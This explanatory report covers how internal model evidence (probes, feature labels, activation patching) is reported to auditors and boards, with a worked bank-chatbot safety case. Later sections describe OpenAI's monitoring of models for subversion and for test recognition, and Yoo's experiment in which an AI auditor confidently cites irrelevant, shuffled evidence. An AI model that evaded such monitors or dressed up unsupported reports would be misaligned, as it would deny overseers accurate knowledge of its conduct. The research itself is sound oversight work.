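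Five reviewers wrote model answers before seeing any reports, then scored 240 reports from 1 to 5. Grounding measures how well a report ties its claims to the wording of the passage. Misuse measures whether a report reads too much into internal evidence, cites too much of it or relies on irrelevant entries, so a lower score is better.

| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
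|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With internal evidence alone, grounding was worse than with surface evidence for 53 of the 60 passages and better for none. With both kinds of evidence, grounding did not get worse, and usefulness improved for 17 passages, tied for 40 and fell for three. Yoo accepts that the gain may be due to the extra material, since the joint package had seven times as many entries as the surface one. Reports with both kinds of evidence were still imprecise about the law. For example, one passage sets out when a system is "not high risk", and the report changed this to "low risk".

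Grounding may have fallen because the surface package gave the auditor sentences to quote and the internal package did not. In one of the ten conditions, the auditor had only the passage. Those reports could show whether internal evidence lowered grounding or surface evidence raised it, but the reviewers did not score them.

A report without internal evidence cannot misuse it, so all 60 surface reports scored 1 for misuse, and some increase was almost inevitable once the auditor received internal evidence. The small differences in correctness mean little, because two reviewers who scored the same reports on 20 of the passages gave the same correctness score only 48% of the time.

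The study's main limitation is that Gemma's activations show how Gemma represents a law, not what the law requires, and an auditor who can read the passage hardly needs them. The results therefore give little indication of whether internal evidence would help in an audit of Gemma itself. They are more informative about how an auditor handles technical evidence that adds little. Both models are also small, and Yoo did not measure how accurate the labels were or test whether human auditors would make the same mistakes.

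### Taking quantity for support

The auditor cited 10.13 entries per report with internal evidence and 3.87 with surface evidence, but the internal package had 19.70 entries on average and the surface package had 3.27. With internal evidence, the auditor therefore cited less in proportion to what it had, though a reader could easily mistake the higher count for thoroughness.

Yoo tested whether the citations depended on relevance with a shuffled control, which paired each passage with internal evidence from a different passage, in the usual format and without warning the auditor. The auditor still cited 9.65 entries per report, nearly as many as before, so the number of citations is almost worthless as a sign of support.

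In 39 of the 60 shuffled reports, correctness still scored 4 out of 5, although misuse scored 5 in every one. One passage, from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, requires inspectors to keep what they learn confidential and lets anyone file a complaint. In the shuffled report, the auditor identified the confidentiality duty but supported it with evidence about transparency from another passage. The auditor could still read the rules themselves, so its conclusion was partly correct even though the evidence was irrelevant.

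A reviewer who checked only the conclusions of those 39 reports could have missed the problem. A program that checks whether each cited entry exists would also have missed it, because all the entries existed. Only three of the 39 reports included a warning about weak evidence. Correctness was also lower with the wrong evidence than with surface evidence for 54 of the 60 passages, and higher for none.

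People make a similar mistake with ordinary citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but this does not establish that checking made them better judges, because some may have checked because they already had doubts.

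No study described here has tested a remedy for this error with internal evidence. The shuffled control can detect it, and an assurer who uses an AI system to draft reports could run that control by swapping the evidence between cases. If the reports still cite the evidence as much and sound as confident, their citations deserve no weight. Yoo also proposes limiting the number of entries but has not tried it. In the existing data, larger packages were misused more and were no more useful. Part of that pattern is probably automatic, because the surface packages were the smallest and the only ones with nothing to misuse.

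### Taking fluency for truth

A chart or a paragraph that makes sense can stop a reader from asking whether it is right. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) saw this happen in *Interpreting Interpretability*, a study in which they gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant also got an explanation tool, either SHAP or one that drew charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable type of model that adds up a separate effect for each input.

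The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled gaps in the data with the average. The model's predictions then spiked at age 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One dismissed it, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

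In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, 97 saw charts with the names of the inputs rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. They were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the real charts, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the model or the tool, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment.

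Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the score on a chart of a single prediction represented, and only 1.9% could do so for a chart of the whole model. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, but some experienced participants relied on intuition and barely examined the explanations.

Written explanations carry the same risk. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent could depart from a fraud classifier's decision if it gave reasons. Its reasons were coherent, but they did not indicate better judgement and led to misplaced confidence. A natural-language autoencoder's fluent descriptions could similarly mislead a board.

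Clearer charts help, but only partly. Kaur and colleagues found that people read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. Among those who saw rearranged charts, GAM users were also less confident in the model than SHAP users, but their deployment ratings were no lower.

Concrete examples have helped readers more. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified cases with an AI system's advice. Some saw which inputs had mattered most, while others saw similar past cases. Only the similar cases improved people's performance, both with tables of data and with text. An assurer reporting internal evidence could print, beside a direction's label, a few of the passages that activate that direction. Readers could then check whether the label fits, but no experiment described here has tested whether this prevents over-reliance.

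### Taking a label for a cause

Like a probe result, a sparse autoencoder label such as "transparency" does not show that the model used that concept. In Yoo's experiment, the auditor cited 93.2% of the labels it received, compared with 33.9% of the token lists and 3.1% of the steering records. The steering records were the closest to a causal test, because only they came from changing the model's activations. When the labels belonged to another passage, the auditor still cited 95.9% of them.

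Yoo ran a separate activation patching test to see how much causal evidence existed. Gemma answered short two-choice questions about either whether a rule was binding or which body had a certain power. Yoo patched one layer and one position at a time and measured how far the right answer recovered. To pass, a location had to beat the 95th percentile of random locations by more than 0.05 and meet a further check on the margin of error.

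For the questions about binding rules, only layers 7 and 8 at the last token passed, recovering 0.197 and 0.143 of the difference against a pass mark of 0.094. No location passed for the questions about powers. When Yoo swapped the order of the answers, layer 10 passed as well, but with a differently worded prompt, no location passed.

These results are weak because they come from six pairs of prompts per type, and the 95% interval for layer 7 runs from 0.03 to 0.40. An effect at the last token that disappears when the wording changes probably has more to do with how Gemma picks an answer than with a stable representation of legal duties. The reports also cited broad labels such as "accountability" as support for their findings, though the auditor had no causal evidence for those labels. The patching test did not examine them one by one, so some may still affect Gemma's answers.

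Better labels seem to help with a related problem. On 20 of the passages, reviewers compared reports based on raw, machine-written labels with reports based on labels that people had revised. Grounding was 1.25 with the raw labels and 3.15 with the revised ones, and misuse fell from 4.00 to 3.25. The raw labels also came without their usual context, so revision may not explain the whole difference. Even an accurate label does not establish a cause, and no study here has tested a way to stop readers from treating it as one. The auditor never saw the patching results, so it is unclear whether they would have made its reports more cautious. Yoo suggests hiding the labels and supplying only the numbers, to test whether readable words lead to too much trust.

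### When visible workings hide a mistake

Showing readers a model's full workings might guard against misleading summaries. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw its formula, which added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the formula used either two or eight inputs.

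The model made serious mistakes on unusual apartments. It overpriced a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because it did not account for how implausible that many bathrooms were. All participants saw the same prediction for this apartment, so any difference in their corrections came from how the researchers had presented the model.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Did people who saw the formula correct the overpriced flat less? |
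|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no difference with it |

People shown the two-input formula predicted what the model would do more accurately, so they had understood it, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. In the first two experiments, people shown the eight-input formula made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers suggest that the extra figures distracted them from the apartment's odd features.

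The warning is the best-tested remedy in these studies. Alerting people that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms improved their corrections, whether or not they could see the formula. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, and an assurer would need another way to find such cases. The researchers suggest that a second model could be trained to flag them, but they did not test this.

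Asking people for their own estimates first also looks promising. The third experiment did this, but it also stopped asking people to guess the model's prediction. The fourth experiment left out that guess too, and without the warning the disadvantage came back, so the early estimates probably removed it in the third. In an audit, a board member could write down what result they expect, and what would worry them, before opening the analyst's findings.

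On ordinary apartments, people with the model did better than people without it, and would have done better still by copying its predictions, so general scepticism would not have been a good remedy. Readers need help spotting the cases where the model fails.

An explanation that helps readers catch one type of error can make them worse at catching another. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes an online experiment in which consumers judged credit decisions. Some decisions relied on wrong data about the applicant, and others on flawed logic. According to Financial Institutions News' *FCA researches explanations to consumers on AI outputs* (2025), an overview of the data available to the algorithm made people worse at spotting wrong data but helped them challenge flawed logic. The FCA recommends testing how explanations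 affect people's decisions instead of relying on the attitudes they report.

Professional knowledge may not be enough to keep readers from misjudging internal evidence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a biased AI system gave them advice with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. That figure covers the advice and the explanations together, so it does not show that the explanations lowered accuracy further.

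### Trusting too little

Experts can also dismiss evidence that would have helped them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on Titanic passenger records. Novices tended to treat its charts as the truth, while experts used them mainly to check ideas they already had and often ignored the charts. Several experts blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly told these apart.

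On ten questions about the results, novices scored 80.9% and experts 74.2%. With so few people, the gap could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that experts always read explanations better. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Naqvi and colleagues suggest that teams could benefit from including both novices and experts, since novices looked more closely at the charts and experts asked more about the data behind them.

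Financial auditors show a similar reluctance. Yamoah (2026) cites a survey by Caseware, a supplier of audit software, in which 88% of auditors believed that AI tools risk undermining professional judgement. Yamoah's own research suggests that highly experienced auditors resist AI-supported advice partly because it threatens their professional identity. Senior partners at an assurance firm could therefore dismiss a sound probe result while their junior staff accept a poor one.

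None of these experiments gave probes, activation descriptions or attribution graphs to working auditors, regulators or board members. In the closest recent study of AI auditing, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people audited generative AI both with and without help from AI agents. The agents' suggestions introduced them to new ways of attacking a system, but could also narrow what they explored next. An auditor who starts from an internal tool's list of suspicious concepts may narrow their search in the same way. Writing down other lines of inquiry before opening the list would be an easy precaution, though its value for auditors is untested.

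## How should internal evidence be reported to a non-specialist?

A report on internal evidence should begin with the decision its reader has to make. Analysts often begin with what they did, such as training a probe on layer 30, and leave the reader to work out whether it matters. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, which draws on interviews with 35 practitioners and a review of more than 400 tools, concludes that existing audit tools focus on evaluation and offer little help with communicating results.

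Take the bank whose chatbot must not give investment advice. A probe on the chatbot's activations flags requests for advice, and a program withholds the reply and refers the customer to a human adviser. To decide whether to open the chatbot to all customers, the bank's board needs to know how many customers a month would still receive investment advice, how many with ordinary questions would be turned away, and what could make those numbers wrong.

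An external auditor has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to support a signed conclusion. The auditor needs the labelled test messages, the threshold, the model version and enough access to rerun the test. A regulator's inspector has to decide whether the bank met a legal duty, or find out why it didn't. The inspector needs a finding that uses the wording of the rule, and records of who knew about any weakness and when.

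ISACA's *The AI Audit Trail From AI Policy to AI Proof*, an opinion piece for practitioners, argues that auditors, lawyers, regulators and boards all eventually ask to see what happened, and don't need "abstract debate about model internals". That is mostly right for an inspector investigating a complaint, since a log of the conversation may settle it. But a launch decision is about future conversations, and a log can't show how often the probe will miss a request in them.

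### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as "structured, defensible arguments", so a good one should survive an attempt to refute it.

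The claim is a statement of what is safe enough, and for what use. The evidence is test results, records and the like. The argument is the reason that evidence, if sound, would make the claim true. Ordinary test reports often leave out the argument, and a non-specialist would struggle to supply it.

A claim also has to define "safe enough". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The bank sets a more modest limit of ten conversations containing unauthorised investment advice out of the million it expects each month.

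*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early framework for AI, sorts the possible arguments into four categories. One is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. The bank can't make a similar argument, because any capable chatbot can give investment advice. It has to argue that very little of the advice will reach customers.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Customers wrongly advised per month, if the steps so far hold |
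|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 1,000 conversations a month contain a request for investment advice | Hand-checked sample from a pilot | 1,000 |
| 2 | The chatbot answers at most 5% of these requests | Its replies to test requests | 50 |
| 3 | The probe stops at least 90% of those answers | The probe's flags on test requests | 5 |

The calculation gives $1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times (1 - 0.9) = 5$, which is within the limit of ten. The case should state the argument's assumption that the chatbot gives advice only when asked.

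Only the third step uses internal evidence. Suppose an auditor collects 200 requests that the chatbot did answer and finds that the probe flags 120 of them. The probe makes a difference only on requests that get past the chatbot, and it catches 60% of those. The 90% was measured on requests in general, most of which the chatbot would have refused anyway. That leaves 20 customers a month with advice they shouldn't have had, so the claim fails even though the 90% was measured correctly. This is a real risk when two safeguards depend on the same model, because a request worded oddly enough to get past one may also get past the other.

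If the test itself were flawed, for example because some of the test requests had also been in the probe's training data, nobody would know the probe's true catch rate. The claim might still be true, but the bank could defend only the figure of 50 from step 2.

Besides delaying, the board could then open the chatbot to only a fifth of customers, which would reduce the 50 to ten. It could also add a safeguard that doesn't use activations, such as a text filter that stops 80% of the answers that get through. OpenAI likewise describes using several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one of them. The layers help only to the extent that they fail on different requests.

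### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of ability. By November, the company said it had introduced safety cases as a process.

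The documentation covers three kinds of safeguard, which are training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the case and giving an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors must get enough access to check that the case is valid. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

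The dissent report is the part most worth copying. A non-specialist can't easily find the weak step in a technical argument, but can follow a written objection and judge whether the reply answers it. The bank's step 3 would have been an obvious step to object to.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. The guidelines also call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block a run. Internal evidence could help with the tracking, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

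OpenAI already uses internal evidence as one step among several in its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning before staff decide whether to pause the work.

Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI shows how to break a broad worry into checkable claims. Zvi quotes four of them: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A probe might help check the last two, but it could reveal little about the first, which depends mainly on training data and rewards.

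### Translating a finding and saying how much it covers

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets out eight requirements for audits that examine a model's internal computation. Before any analysis, experts in the field define the property that matters. At the bank, a compliance officer would have to say whether "Should I pay off my mortgage or buy shares?" counts as a request for investment advice. Technical auditors then locate and validate the circuits (groups of components) responsible for that property. Someone translates the resulting explanation into the field's own concepts and estimates how much it covers. If the developer corrects a fault, the auditors check that the correction lasts and has no side effects. For instance, a chatbot retrained to refuse disguised requests for advice should still refuse them after the next update, and should still explain what a bond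 is.

The paper argues that current methods fail two of these requirements. They can't locate circuits automatically in large models, and they can't translate circuits faithfully into the field's concepts while measuring how much the translation covers. The second failure matters more for a report to non-specialists. For example, coverage scores for attribution graphs give the share of a model's computation that passes through readable parts, but a hospital can't convert that into a share of patients.

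Translation also loses coverage of its own. Suppose an analyst's explanation accounts for 80% of what separates urgent from routine cases in a hospital's sorting model, and that clinical terms such as "chest pain" capture 60% of that explanation. The version that doctors read then covers

$$0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$$

of the difference. An analyst who reports 80% beside the clinical terms has attached the right number to the wrong explanation. Even 48% is an average, which might be 70% for heart attacks and 10% for strokes, so a hospital should ask for it by condition.

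A probe doesn't require a search for circuits because it doesn't explain the computation. Its coverage is the share of real use that resembles the test. If every test message was short and in English, and 70% of the bank's real conversations are too, the test covers 70% of them.

### What the full report should contain

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit reports follow a standard structure covering the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, the reasoning behind them and recommendations. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while outsiders would get a summary or a version with sensitive details removed. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The report would also list the conditions under which each finding expires, as a live certificate would.

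Stating the level of assurance matters because readers tend to assume that the auditor checked more than was possible. Lin and Liu point to long-standing research on the gap between what financial auditors can verify and what users of the accounts expect. Readers may make the same mistake with a finding about one probe, since "the auditors looked inside the model" sounds like a complete inspection.

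Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a full assurance process around five requirements. It should examine both how people built a system and what the system does, cover every stage and everyone involved, give clear instructions, lead to specific improvements, and have evidence that it works. The prototype has four parts:

- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage
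- interview questions for each group, from leaders and developers to users and affected communities
- a rubric for judging the process and its results against good practice
- a report template, modelled on business accounting, that includes recommendations

The process has no special method for activations, but it would catch problems that a purely technical report misses. For example, the bank's table of responsibilities might show that nobody is assigned to retest the probe after an update, and interviews with the human advisers could show that they are too busy to take the customers referred to them.

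The early tests were encouraging but small. The research team itself applied the process to the document-tagging tool and the housing tool, and reported that it found issues specific to each. The team then interviewed six experienced practitioners about the framework's usability and likely effectiveness. Two lessons were that assurers need flexibility in carrying out the process and that its timing matters. This work does not show that a board would make better decisions after reading one of the reports, and Kim and colleagues say that larger and longer studies are still necessary.

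### A probe result rewritten for a board

An analyst at the bank might record the probe's test like this:

> The logistic probe uses mean-pooled layer-30 activations from model build 4.2. The held-out test set contained 400 positives and 10,000 negatives, all English and single-turn. The probe's AUROC was 0.99. At a threshold of 0.9, it flagged 90% of the positives (95% CI 87–93%) and 1.0% of the negatives.

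Here TPR is the catch rate and FPR the false positive rate. The record is a good one for an auditor. A board member would struggle to find a reason in it to vote either way. The board's version takes 117 words:

> A monitor catches most requests for investment advice, which our chatbot must not give. It reads the chatbot's internal signals and redirects the customer to an adviser. We tested it on 400 such requests and 10,000 other messages, all short and in English, like 70% of real conversations. It missed 1 request in 10 and wrongly flagged 1 in 100 of the other messages, or about 10,000 false alarms a month. We have not tested long conversations, other languages or requests worded to get past the chatbot's refusals. These results are valid until 1 June, or until we update the chatbot if that is sooner. They do not yet justify opening the chatbot to all customers in March.

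The note reports errors instead of accuracy, and gives the false positive rate as a number of customers per month. It lists the untested cases in the main text, where they are hard to skip. It has an expiry date because customers may start asking different questions even if the chatbot stays the same. It omits the AUROC because the board can't learn from it how the probe performs at the threshold the bank will use.

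A misleading version of the same result could be much shorter and more pleasant to read:

> Our analysts looked inside the chatbot's mind and can now see when it is thinking about investment advice. The detector is 99% accurate, so customers are protected and the chatbot is ready for launch.

| Wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "looked inside the chatbot's mind", "thinking about" | The probe calculates a score from activations. It may be responding to something that often accompanies such requests, such as the names of companies. |
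| "can now see when" | The probe missed one request in ten. |
| "99% accurate" | The calculation is correct, but 10,000 of the 10,400 test messages were innocent. A probe that never flagged anything would have scored 96%. |
| "so customers are protected" | Nobody tested requests worded to get past the chatbot's refusals, which are the ones that lead to harm. |
| "ready for launch" | This is the board's decision, and the note gives no model version, expiry date or list of untested cases to help with it. |

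An analyst could defend most of these phrases individually, so a reviewer who checks only that the numbers are correct might approve the note. A better check is to ask what a reader would do after reading it.

### Does a short report lose the caveats that matter?

Every summary leaves something out, and specialists reasonably worry that it will be something important. The person who cuts a caveat is rarely the one harmed if it turns out to matter. In the imaginary hospital audit that Lan and colleagues describe, the fatal flaw was the choice of measure, which almost any summary would have left out.

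One way to choose is to ask which caveats could change the decision. Without the probe, the bank expects 50 customers a month to receive unauthorised advice, and its limit is ten. With a catch rate of $t$, it stays within the limit as long as

$$50\,(1-t) \le 10, \quad \text{that is, } t \ge 0.8.$$

The margin of error on the catch rate can go in an appendix, because even at its low end, 87%, 6.5 customers a month would receive advice. The board's page should state that 30% of conversations are unlike the test messages. If requests are spread evenly and the probe caught nothing in that 30%, its overall catch rate would be 63%, and about 18 or 19 customers a month would receive advice. The page should also state that requests worded to get past the chatbot could lower the catch rate by a similar amount, as the auditor's 200 examples did in the safety case. Together, these two caveats are the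 reason for the "not yet" in the page's last sentence.

This rule works only for caveats that someone has recognised as important. The rest are usually handled with a layered report, which starts with the board's note, followed by a few pages on method and then the test data, code and settings. Each sentence in the note has a reference to the passage that supports it. If an auditor later discovers that 50 of the test messages had the wrong labels, they can follow the references back to the sentences that need correcting. Lan and colleagues propose software for tracking which claims depend on which assumptions, which could automate part of this work.

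Layering a report keeps its caveats traceable but doesn't ensure that anyone reads them. Brundage and colleagues would give boards the full report, but most directors will probably stop at the first page. The bank could borrow the idea of a dissent report from OpenAI and ask a colleague to read the lower layers and write a paragraph on anything there that could reverse the note's conclusion. The board would read that paragraph alongside the note.

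Outsiders have a harder time because the company may have removed details from their copy. Apollo's reports on OpenAI should partly remedy this. According to Zvi, they will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect readers' ability to judge its conclusions.
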